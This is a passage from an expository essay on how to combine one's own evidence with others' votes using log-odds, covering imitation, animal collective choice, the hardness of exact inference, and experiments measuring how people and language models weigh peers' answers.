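Suppose A reports a probability of 0.9, and B and C each report 0.7. A's odds are 9 to 1, and B's and C's are 2.33 to 1. B and C both started from A's odds and came down to 2.33 to 1, so each must have found evidence of almost 4 to 1 against H. The combined odds are therefore 2.33 × 2.33 / 9 = 0.60, a probability of 0.38. The doctor should think H is probably false, even though all three peers think it is probably true. If A had reported a higher probability and B and C had still reported 0.7, their evidence against H would have to be stronger.

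Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation. In their example, a tourist sees locals queueing outside a café and later learns that the local paper gave it three stars. If the review is better than she would have guessed from the queue, she should think *less* of the café than before. The locals had presumably read the review too, so the queue owes more to the review, and less to their own experience of the café, than she had thought.

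The correction grows with the number of followers. If ten people hear A and then report separately, the doctor should add up their ten reports and subtract A's report nine times. This is the formula for a shared prior again, with A's report in place of the prior. If they instead report one after another, each having heard everyone before, the last report already contains all the evidence, so the doctor should use only that one.

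*Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* (2014), the published version of the paper, proves more generally that a rational person imitates, on net, at most one person in any interconnected group. In the example, the weights are 1 for B, 1 for C and −1 for A, which sum to 1. The theorem assumes that people can work out everything relevant in the reports they see. If the doctor hears B and C but not A, she can't subtract A's report and has to estimate how much of their agreement comes from A.

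People who skip the correction can make large errors. If people report one after another, and each adds all the earlier reports to their own evidence as though those reports were independent, the tenth report counts the first person's evidence 256 times and the ninth person's once. Eyster and Rabin show that even much milder double counting gives a society some chance of becoming completely confident of the wrong answer.

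### The sticklebacks' recursive rule

The subtraction doesn't work when peers reveal only a choice, such as a fish swimming left or right. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja's simple rule treats the other animals' choices as independent, but they also built a version that takes the order of the choices into account.

The observer keeps a running figure S, the odds in favour of place x over place y given the choices so far, and S starts at 1. To interpret the next choice, the observer has to guess what the other animal knew. It can't assume that the other animal had the same information as itself, because the choice would then tell it nothing new. It assumes instead that the other animal's information pointed toward the better place. In the version that best fitted the data, this information was worth 5 to 1. Combined with the earlier choices, which the other animal also saw, it gives the probability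 of going to y as

1 / (1 + S/5) if y is better, and 1 / (1 + 5S) if x is better

The observer then sees the choice and multiplies S by the probability of that choice if x is better, divided by its probability if y is better. It uses the new S to interpret the next animal's choice, and so on.

The first animal goes to y with probability 5/6 if y is better and 1/6 if x is better. If it goes to y, S becomes 0.2. The second animal then goes to y with probability 0.96 if y is better, and still 0.5 if x is better, because it may be following the first. Its choice of y therefore lowers S only from 0.2 to 0.104. The first two choices now favour y by 9.6 to 1. The third animal goes to x despite this with probability 0.34 if x is better and 0.02 if y is better, so if it does go to x, S rises to 1.75. The observer should then favour x, although two of the three animals went to y.

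| Choices so far | Odds under the recursive rule | Odds under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| y | 5 to 1 for y | 2.5 to 1 for y |
| y, y | 9.6 to 1 for y | 6.3 to 1 for y |
| y, y, y | 14 to 1 for y | 16 to 1 for y |
| y, y, x | 1.75 to 1 for x | 2.5 to 1 for y |
| y, y, y, x | 1.3 to 1 for x | 6.3 to 1 for y |
| y, y, y, y, x | 1.05 to 1 for x | 16 to 1 for y |

A lone dissenter outweighs up to four animals that went the other way, but not five. Unlike in a cascade, agreeing choices always carry some evidence, because these animals choose by probability matching, so an animal that went to y could always have gone to x. Each further animal at y adds a little under 5 to the odds, whereas an animal choosing independently would multiply them by 5.

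The two rules disagree sharply about the last three rows, yet both fit the stickleback data well. One reason is that sequences like these are rare. Most groups stay close to unanimous, and for those groups the two rules predict similar behaviour. After two fish have gone to y, for example, the third also goes to y with probability 0.91 under the recursive rule and 0.86 under the simple one.

The simple rule also fits best with a lower reliability, 2.5 to 1 per fish compared with 5 to 1 in the recursive version, so it already makes some allowance for fish following one another. A doctor who took her accuracy figure from colleagues working alone would be making no such allowance.

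A rule that accurately predicts where fish go can still give inaccurate odds. After ten fish in a row at y, the recursive rule gives odds of 48 to 1 in favour of y, and the simple rule gives about 9,500 to 1. The two rules predict similar behaviour, with a fish going to y 98% of the time under the recursive rule and almost always under the simple one. But an observer whose own evidence favours x by 100 to 1 should choose x under the recursive rule and y under the simple one.

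### Silence and delay

In the examples so far, everyone has to answer in turn. If people can answer whenever they like, the doctor may also learn something from those who haven't answered yet. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation on Social Networks* (Karamched, Stolarczyk and colleagues, 2018) models people who answer once their log-odds reach an upper or a lower threshold, as in the drift-diffusion model. If someone is still silent, their log-odds must be between the two thresholds.

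If the thresholds are equally far from zero and evidence for either answer is equally easy to find, the doctor learns nothing about H from colleagues' silence as long as nobody has answered. For every run of evidence that would have kept a colleague silent if H is true, there is an equally probable run if H is false, with the evidence for and against H swapped, that would also have kept the colleague silent.

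A person's silence can be evidence when the thresholds are unequal. In one of Karamched and colleagues' examples, a person says no when her log-odds reach −1 but yes only when they reach +2, and each piece of evidence moves them up by 1, down by 1, or not at all. If H were false, she would probably have said no early on. Her silence is therefore evidence for H, and its weight approaches 0.5 as time passes, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. That is weak evidence from one person, but the weights of people who work separately add up, so ten silent colleagues like her would contribute 5, or about 148 to 1.

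If she then says yes, her answer replaces what the doctor had inferred from her silence, so the doctor should count about 2 for her in total, not 2.5. A person who decides alone at a threshold of 2 has evidence worth about 2, however long she took. If she may have been listening to somebody the doctor can't hear, her yes is worth slightly more than 2, because that person's answer may have pushed her well past the threshold and the doctor hasn't yet counted the evidence behind it.

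Once someone has answered, silence becomes informative even when the thresholds are symmetric. Bate and colleagues describe three agents, Blue, Green and Pink, who can all see one another and who decide when their log-odds reach 1 or −1. Blue reaches 1 and says yes, which adds 1 to the log-odds of the other two. Green goes from 0.016 to 1.016 and says yes at once. Pink goes from −0.135 to 0.865, just short of the threshold. But Pink can now see that Green followed, so Green's own evidence must have favored yes. This adds another 0.361 to Pink's log-odds and takes Pink past the threshold too.

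In this model, an agent who decides alone is right 73% of the time, which gives its vote a weight of 1. The log-odds rule would therefore add 3 for the three yeses, but the correct figure is between 1 and 1.36. Blue's yes adds 1 and Green's adds 0.361. Pink's hesitation shows that Pink's own evidence pointed slightly toward no, so Pink's yes counts a little against H.

Silence from Green after Blue's answer would have counted as −0.361. Suppose one of ten colleagues says yes, two immediately agree and the other seven say nothing. With the same figures, the doctor should add 1 + 2 × 0.361 − 7 × 0.361, or about −0.8. From an even prior, the probability of H is then only 0.31, even though three people have said yes and nobody has said no.

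The silent colleagues can make the same calculation. Karamched and colleagues found that if enough people stay silent after a first answer, they can all conclude from one another's silence that the answer was wrong, and choose the opposite. With Bate and colleagues' figures, this happens when an undecided person sees six more people stay silent than follow the first answer.

In Bate and colleagues' simulations, lingering indecision was often a sign that the first answer was wrong. When it was wrong, most groups of up to about 30 still had undecided members after everyone had finished reacting. When it was right, everyone had decided within two rounds of reactions in about 60% of the smaller groups. Later answers need to be weighed with care, because one that matches what the group already expects of its undecided members adds little evidence, while one that goes against that expectation can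 add a lot.

### How hard the exact calculation can be

When ten colleagues speak in turn, the doctor can apply the chain rule because she hears everything that each of them heard. If they talk in corridors, she doesn't hear everything they heard, so to judge how probable a colleague's answer was, she has to consider everyone who might have influenced that colleague, directly or through others.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies a network of people who each get one private signal. In every round, each person announces the answer they think more probable, sees the announcements of certain others, and updates. The first announcements reveal the signals. For the second, each person adds up the weights of the signals they have learned about, as in the log-odds rule. By the third, the announcements a person has seen may depend on people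 they can't see, and working out which answer is more probable is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their proof builds one of those problems into a network. On a map of towns and roads, a set of towns is a cover if every road has at least one end in the set. Finding out whether a map has a small cover is known to be hard. In the network, each town has a person with a private signal, and each road has a person who sees only the two towns at its ends and says yes if either had a positive signal. An observer sees only the people on the roads, who all say yes, so she can infer that the towns with positive signals form a cover. How strongly this supports H depends on how many signals were positive, and so on how small a cover can be. One more person's evidence offsets most of this support, so that the observer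 should be nearly certain of one answer if the map has a small cover and nearly certain of the other if it has only large ones. Even a rough approximation of her probability would therefore show whether the map has a small cover.

The problem is still NP-hard in general when people announce exact probabilities instead of a yes or no. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), by the same researchers, proves that with yes-or-no announcements over many rounds, the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think some of those problems are harder than the map problem.

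In all these results, the private signals are independent given the truth, so independent evidence is not enough to make the calculation easy. The log-odds rule is easy because the *answers* are also independent given the truth. Each answer therefore has a weight that doesn't depend on the others, and the doctor only has to add the weights.

Some kinds of dependence are manageable too. Hązła and colleagues give a fast method for networks in which an observer can see everyone who influences the people she sees, such as cascades in which people answer one at a time. If people announce exact probabilities, the calculation is also fast when each person's evidence can reach the observer by only one route, because she can add the new evidence in each announcement without counting any of it twice.

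The hardness results are about the worst possible networks and how the work grows as networks get larger, so they don't show that a typical group is intractable. Ten colleagues with yes-or-no tests have only 1,024 possible combinations of results, and a computer can check them all. The doctor's main difficulty is knowing who heard whom, and in what order. If her colleagues write down their answers before they talk, she doesn't need to know this, and she can add up the votes as long as their evidence is independent.

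## Testing how people, animals and language models weigh the two sources

Researchers can test the log-odds rule by giving someone private evidence and a set of votes, varying the strength of each, and fitting the equation

stated log-odds = c + b₁ × (private log-odds) + b₂ × (social log-odds)

Private log-odds here are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the private evidence. Social log-odds are the margin times the vote weight. Someone who follows the rule exactly has c = 0 and both coefficients equal to 1. A coefficient of 0.5 on the votes means the person gives them half the correct weight.

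In the doctor's example with an even prior, the rule gives the condition a probability of 0.44 after the three-to-seven vote. If she halved the weight of the votes, the log-odds would be 1.386 − 0.811 = 0.575, a probability of 0.64, and she would keep her diagnosis.

### What a coefficient can hide

A participant may have a low coefficient on the votes because they underestimate the voters' accuracy. If the experimenter assumes the voters are 60% accurate and the participant believes they are 55% accurate, a participant who uses the rule perfectly will have a coefficient of about 0.5. Dasaratha and He's participants estimated an accuracy of 63% as 57%, and that error alone would produce a coefficient of 0.53. Telling participants the accuracy helps only if they believe it and also believe that the votes are independent.

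Many experiments record choices instead of probabilities, so the size of the coefficients has no fixed benchmark. If a person always picks the likelier answer, even slight evidence settles the choice, and the coefficients grow without limit. The coefficients equal 1 if the person instead matches probabilities, choosing an answer 70% of the time when it is 70% likely. Random slips lower both coefficients. For choice data, the ratio of b₂ to b₁ is therefore more informative than either coefficient alone.

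Stated probabilities can mislead because people may avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose a participant follows the rule but never reports more than 0.9. One private signal with an accuracy of 0.7 has a weight of 0.847, and she reports 0.7. Four unanimous votes of the same accuracy have a combined weight of 3.389, but a report of 0.9 has log-odds of only 2.197. She will appear to give the votes 65% of their weight because four votes together exceed her reporting limit.

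An average can also fail to describe any individual participant. If half the participants follow the rule and half ignore the votes, the coefficient on the votes will be near 0.5.

### Sticklebacks, zebrafish and ants

Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja fitted their version of the rule to earlier experiments on three-spined sticklebacks. Groups of two, four or eight fish chose between two refuges while experimenters moved resin replicas of fish toward one refuge or both. When the refuges were identical, the fish had no private reason to prefer either, so the model's prediction depended only on the margin. A single reliability of 2.2 to 1 per fish fitted all 19 combinations of group size and replicas well, with 20 trials of each. The best-fitting reliability was 2.9 when the replicas differed in size, shape or pattern, and 2.6 when a replica predator stood on one side. An overall value of 2.5,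 equivalent to an accuracy of 0.71, fits all three sets of data well, but so does any value from about 2 to 4.

Of the three experiments, only the predator experiment puts private and social evidence in conflict. In the best fit, the odds are 9.5 to 1 against a lone fish choosing the predator's side. The probability that the fish goes to that side would rise to 42% if two companions were heading there, and to 65% if three were.

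These fits support the form of the rule more than its weights. Neither of two identical refuges is the correct choice, so nobody can measure how often sticklebacks choose correctly between them, or whether 2.5 reflects too much trust or too little. The fits also assume probability matching. Under that assumption, 2.5 describes how steeply the fish respond to the margin, but it would mean something else if they choose in another way.

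The stickleback data do not clearly support even the margin. Arganda and colleagues found that the data fit about as well if a fish at one refuge counts as half a vote against the other, or as no vote against it, as they do if it counts as a full vote. The groups were too small to distinguish these possibilities.

Arganda and colleagues got a clearer result with zebrafish. They put one fish between two glass-walled chambers holding different numbers of other fish, and measured how long it stayed near each over five minutes. In the best-fitting model, fish on one side were not evidence against the other side. The fitted probability that a side is good is 0.08 with no fish there, 0.31 with one, 0.69 with two and 0.92 with three, and it can hardly rise further with more fish. A zebrafish choosing between three fish and six should therefore go to the six 52% of the time. Under the margin rule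 with the sticklebacks' reliability, it would go there 94% of the time.

Argentine ants fall between these cases. An ant choosing whether to turn left or right responds to the difference between the two sides when numbers are low and to the proportion when they are high. To fit the ant data, Arganda and colleagues also had to assume that ants sometimes turn at random, perhaps because of rough ground or collisions.

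Mann shows how an experimenter could infer a proportion rule that no animal uses. In simulations of ten rational agents choosing in turn, each agent used the exact order of earlier choices. When Mann averaged over all the orders that could produce a given count, the probability of choosing an option rose almost in a straight line with the share of earlier agents who had chosen it. Biologists who record only the counts could easily mistake that average for the animals' rule.

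Recording the order of choices would allow a sharper test. In Mann's model, an agent that sees a run of choices for B and then one for A will choose A more often than not, however long the run. The recursive rule that Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja fitted to sticklebacks predicts this only for runs of up to four. An experiment in which five replicas go one way and then a sixth goes the other would distinguish the two models.

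Mann also warns against applying weights measured in the laboratory to wild animals. If a tank has fewer stray smells and shadows than a river, a fish in the tank is less likely to perceive anything that contradicts its companions, so it will follow them more. The same fish might look much more independent in the river.

Other models make different assumptions about what the animals are trying to achieve. Mann (2020), in *Collective decision-making by rational agents with differing preferences*, points out that a vegan learns very little from a steak house's popularity. Similarly, an animal that ignores its companions may want something different. *Adversity magnifies the importance of social information in decision-making* addresses a pattern that earlier models failed to explain, in which some animals follow the majority more when every option gets worse. The paper attributes the failure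 partly to those models' assumption that only one option is correct, which the log-odds rule also makes.

### People who trust their own draws more

Most experiments on people build on one by Anderson and Holt (1997). In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) credit it as the first to document information cascades in a laboratory. In the standard design, participants take turns guessing which of two possibilities is true. Each has a private signal and sees the earlier guesses.

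In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker combined the results of many such experiments and found that people followed their own signals more often than was best for them, judged by what would have paid off given how earlier participants behaved. This standard is fairer than the theoretical one because real participants make mistakes, so their guesses should count for somewhat less. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel re-analyzed the results in 2013 with more data and a modified method, and found the same bias, but smaller. De Filippis and colleagues reported in 2022 that the bias appears only when a person's signal conflicts with the social information. If so, a single coefficient is misleading, and researchers should fit agreement and conflict separately.

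These findings have many possible explanations. Participants may doubt other people's competence, overrate their own, or neglect what they learned first. Some may follow their own signals to help later participants, who learn more from a guess that reveals a signal.

Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, ruled out most of these explanations by giving participants other people's evidence instead of their guesses. An urn held 20 red and white balls, of which between 4 and 16 were red. A participant drew some balls, putting each one back, and a partner drew others from the same urn. The participant then guessed the number of red balls, earning more for a closer guess. Conlon and colleagues regressed the guesses on the participant's own draws and the partner's draws, measuring each as red balls minus white. The benchmark is similar to the one for the log-odds regression,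 although the guess here is a number of balls. A ball is equally informative whoever draws it, so the two coefficients should be equal.

| How participants learned the partner's draws | Weight relative to their own draws |
|---|---|
| Discussion with the partner | 0.46 |
| Report from the experimenter | 0.13 |
| Report from the experimenter, then discussion | 0.54 |
| Sitting beside the partner and watching | 0.59 |
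| Display on a screen | 0.83 |
| Display on a screen, with no action needed for their own draws | 0.96 |

The rows with discussion or a report alone come from 500 people in Chennai, India. Another 292 people there took part in the experiment that included watching, and 4,489 people in Britain and the United States took part online. The Chennai participants who watched their partner saw the balls themselves, so they had no reason to distrust the report, but they still gave the partner's draws only 59% of the weight they gave their own.

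In the online experiment, people gave their partner's draws less weight when they had to click a button to make their own. When both sets of draws appeared automatically, the remaining gap of 4% was too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that making their own draws was a cause of the bias. Doubling the stakes made no difference. In a survey afterwards, 77% of participants said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but these participants still gave their partner's draws 15% less weight.

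Even the small online bias would matter in a close case. If the doctor gave her colleagues' votes 83% of their proper weight, the probability of the condition after the three-to-seven vote would be 0.51 instead of 0.44, and she would narrowly keep her diagnosis. If she gave them 46%, the probability would be 0.65. A doctor who orders a test, waits for it and reads it herself is probably more like the participants who clicked than those who just watched the screen.

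Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, found that people in networks of 18 similarly held to their private signals. Each person received a private signal that was correct 70% of the time, guessed, saw their neighbours' guesses, and guessed again. More than 92% of first guesses followed the private signal, so the neighbours' first guesses were close to the independent votes that the log-odds rule requires. Participants in the minority still tended to keep their guess, though less often as the majority against them grew.

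In one network, a single participant, the connector, linked nine people to the other eight. The experimenters reran the experiment without giving the connector a signal. Over 70% of the errors the connector had made when in the minority disappeared. The other participants also copied the connector more, perhaps because they knew the connector had no signal to stick to. A person may therefore have good reason to discount other people's later guesses if those people also give their own evidence too much weight.

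### When people give others too much weight

People make the opposite error when votes share sources. Agranov and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Enke and Zimmermann as evidence that people neglect the correlation between pieces of information. They also describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker that put people who neglected the correlation at a disadvantage. In one version, participants chose one at a time after seeing earlier choices. In the other, four people chose at once, then another four, and so on.

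When four people have all seen the same earlier choices, an observer should correct for the overlap, but participants rarely did. In the version where four people chose at a time, participants would have done much better on average by using only their own signals.

The same habit can lead a person to give others' judgments too little weight in some cases and too much in others. Suppose someone gives every vote half its proper weight and never asks whether the votes are independent. In the last section's cascade, where each test was worth 2 to 1, any run of two or more yeses was worth 4 to 1. This person would treat two yeses as worth 2 to 1, which is too little, four as worth 4 to 1, which happens to be correct, and ten as worth 32 to 1, which is eight times too much. No experiment described here tests this exact account, but it shows why "people underweight others" is not a safe summary.

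People tend to undervalue separate evidence that someone else collected, especially if it contradicts their own, and to overvalue the opinion of a fifth person who is only repeating what the other four said.

### Margin or proportion

Researchers can tell the log-odds rule from a pure proportion rule by varying the size of the group. A vote of 20 to 10 should have the same effect as a vote of 10 to 0 under the log-odds rule with a known accuracy, but the same effect as a vote of 2 to 1 under a pure proportion rule.

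*Bayesian decision making in human collectives with binary choices* (Eguíluz, Masuda and Fernández-Gracia, 2018) analysed two such datasets. In one, two groups of 31 people met in person and answered 100 questions with two possible answers. In the other, two groups of 52 answered 120 questions online. People first answered alone. They then answered again over several rounds, each time after seeing how many of the last few respondents had chosen each answer. The number of respondents counted increased from round to round.

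The margin rule fitted both sets reasonably well. The fitted weights imply that people treated each earlier respondent as if they were right about 57% of the time in person and 53% online, well below the 71% for sticklebacks. The earlier respondents may not have deserved much more trust, since in the same fits someone who saw an evenly split vote was right only about 55% of the time.

A pure proportion rule failed. The same proportion had a stronger effect when it came from more people, although the effect seemed to level off as groups grew. But some other formulas did slightly better than the margin rule. The best one for the in-person data, after rearranging, gives the probability of a correct answer as roughly

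(earlier correct answers + 1.5) / (earlier answers + 2.4)

and the best one online has the same form. This is a close relative of Laplace's rule of succession. It depends on both number and proportion in small groups, and almost entirely on proportion in large ones.

The rule of succession can fit people's answers even if nobody looks at anyone else's, so a good fit doesn't show that people reason as Laplace did. Suppose people answer independently and are right 80% of the time on half the questions, the easy ones, and 50% of the time on the rest. If three people have answered a question correctly, it is probably an easy one, and the next person will be right 74% of the time, compared with 52% after three wrong answers. An analyst who pooled the questions would see a difference that looks like social influence, though it comes only from how hard the questions are.

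Eguíluz and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also fitting each question separately. The answers still roughly follow the margin rule's curve, and these fits are better evidence for the rule because difficulty is fixed within a question.

*A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"* discusses three online experiments that asked people directly for probabilities. The 886 participants, all in the United States, imagined a game show in which a randomly chosen jury had voted on whether a statement was true. In the first two experiments, participants saw the count but not the statement. For a vote of 12 true and 17 false, the three models under comparison give quite different answers:

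| Model | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 0.42 |
| Romeijn and Atkinson's model, with unknown accuracy above one half | 0.18 |
| Margin rule, with an accuracy of 0.6 | 0.12 |

The first experiment used 18 votes chosen so that the models' predictions would differ. Participants' average answers correlated at 0.92 with the rule of succession, 0.79 with Romeijn and Atkinson's model and −0.08 with the margin rule. The difference between 0.92 and 0.79 was not statistically significant, but the rule of succession was also the best match for about three quarters of individual participants. The margin rule fit the answers best when each vote was treated as a reported probability of only about 0.51, which is almost no evidence.

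In the third experiment, participants judged real trivia statements and then saw a jury's vote. The rule of succession again did best overall, but it was the best match for fewer than half of the participants. The Comment also stresses that the other models better describe a substantial share of people.

These results are evidence against the margin rule as a description of people, but they don't show that the participants reasoned badly. Nobody told them how accurate the jurors were, and without that information the margin rule was not the right way to calculate the answer. A participant who thought that most people get some statements wrong had good reason to stay close to 50%. Others may have just reported the percentage of jurors who voted "true", which requires no theory and gives nearly the same figure as the rule of succession. A correlation can't distinguish between these participants,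 and it would stay the same if everyone moved their answers halfway toward 50%.

People sometimes give too much weight to numbers. *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017) found that, under certain conditions, people preferred a product with more reviews to one with fewer, even when the less-reviewed product was probably better according to a statistical model. So people don't simply ignore the size of a group, but they may treat it as a sign of popularity rather than use it to judge how much the reviews reveal.

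A test of the margin rule needs participants who know the accuracy and have no reason to doubt independence. Agranov and colleagues met both conditions in an experiment with 606 participants. An urn held six balls of one colour and four of the other, so each draw matched the majority colour with probability 0.6. In one condition, groups of eight saw everyone's draws for 20 rounds and guessed the majority colour each round. A participant only had to keep a running count and choose the colour drawn more often.

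After the first eight draws, about 84% of participants chose correctly by this standard. Over the whole game, the chance of choosing a colour rose gradually with its lead, instead of jumping as soon as it was ahead. When the lead was 14 or less, participants chose the leading colour only 73% of the time. Many of those cases were close, but a lead of 14 gives odds of 292 to 1 in favour of the leading colour. Choice noise would produce this gradual rise if people make more mistakes when they find the comparison harder. Sorting the cases by proportion gave similar results, so the gradual rise doesn't settle whether participants were comparing margins or proportions.

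In another condition, participants saw all the draws and everyone's earlier guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn beyond the draws, so their coefficient in the regression should have been zero. Participants relied on them heavily when the draws were nearly even, and this made them right about 5% more often. Departing from the rule helped because the rule assumes that people read the evidence correctly, and someone who may have lost count can use other people's guesses as evidence about the count.

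### Language models

Language models suit the regression because an experimenter can state every accuracy in the prompt and repeat the question many times. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, all since overtaken by newer ones: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

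Each model received an even prior, one private clue, and the answers of one to three advisers. The prompt labelled each adviser as a human or an AI. The clue and the advisers had the same stated accuracy, which was 0.55 in a legal task, 0.667 in a medical one and 0.70 in an investment one. The models reasoned step by step, chose an answer and stated their confidence. The researchers then regressed the log-odds of the stated confidence on the log-odds from each source. The benchmark was a coefficient of 1 for each source.

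| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on private clue | Weight on advisers | Accuracy implied by the advisers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.58 |
| Medical | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Human and AI advisers received nearly the same weight. The paper interprets the high figure in the legal task as a shift toward conformity under uncertainty, similar to the effect of social pressure on people. Judging by the last column, there may be a simpler explanation. The models may have responded too weakly to the stated accuracy and treated all advisers as right about 60% of the time, which would give poor advisers too much weight and good ones too little. This doesn't explain why the models did not also give too much weight to the equally poor private clue in the legal task. Each accuracy appeared in only one task, so the experiment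 can't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of asking about law.

The coefficient of 1.55 also makes the models' error look larger than it is. At an accuracy of 0.55, each vote has very little weight, so exaggerating it by half barely changes the probability. When the evidence in the legal task made an answer 65% likely, the models' average confidence was 68%. The gap was larger in the investment task, even though the coefficients there were closer to 1. The models' average confidence was 87% for answers that were 93% likely.

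Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, varied the number and identity of the peers without telling the models how accurate the peers were. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions, along with the unanimous answer of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. The peers' answer was right half the time by design. When nine peers were wrong about a reading-comprehension question, the models gave the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the peers were experts and 16% if they were other language models.

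For Llama, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the log-odds of the two answers directly. On the same reading questions, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. The average shift per vote corresponds to an accuracy of 0.71 for experts, 0.60 for language models and 0.56 for friends. Giving experts more weight is reasonable, since Llama had no information showing that these experts were no more accurate than chance. The experiment therefore measures the reliability Llama assigns to each source but doesn't test whether it combines the sources correctly.

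In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Some of the groups were real, such as AI systems and humans, but the largest drop, to 4.2%, came from calling the model's group "blue" and the peers' group "green". These colours are unrelated to accuracy, so they should not change the weight of a vote.

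When seven peers from a model's own group gave the wrong answer and one peer from the other group gave the right one, the models followed the majority 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody dissented. Under the log-odds rule, a dissenting vote can make the majority's answer more likely to be right only if the dissenter is wrong more often than chance or the dissent reveals something about how the majority reached its answer, and the prompts gave the models no reason to believe either.

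Soffer and colleagues obtained these figures by asking the models for only an answer. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they followed the unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time. The average effects of belonging to the same group or a different one also became too small to distinguish from chance, although the blue and green labels still had a slight effect.
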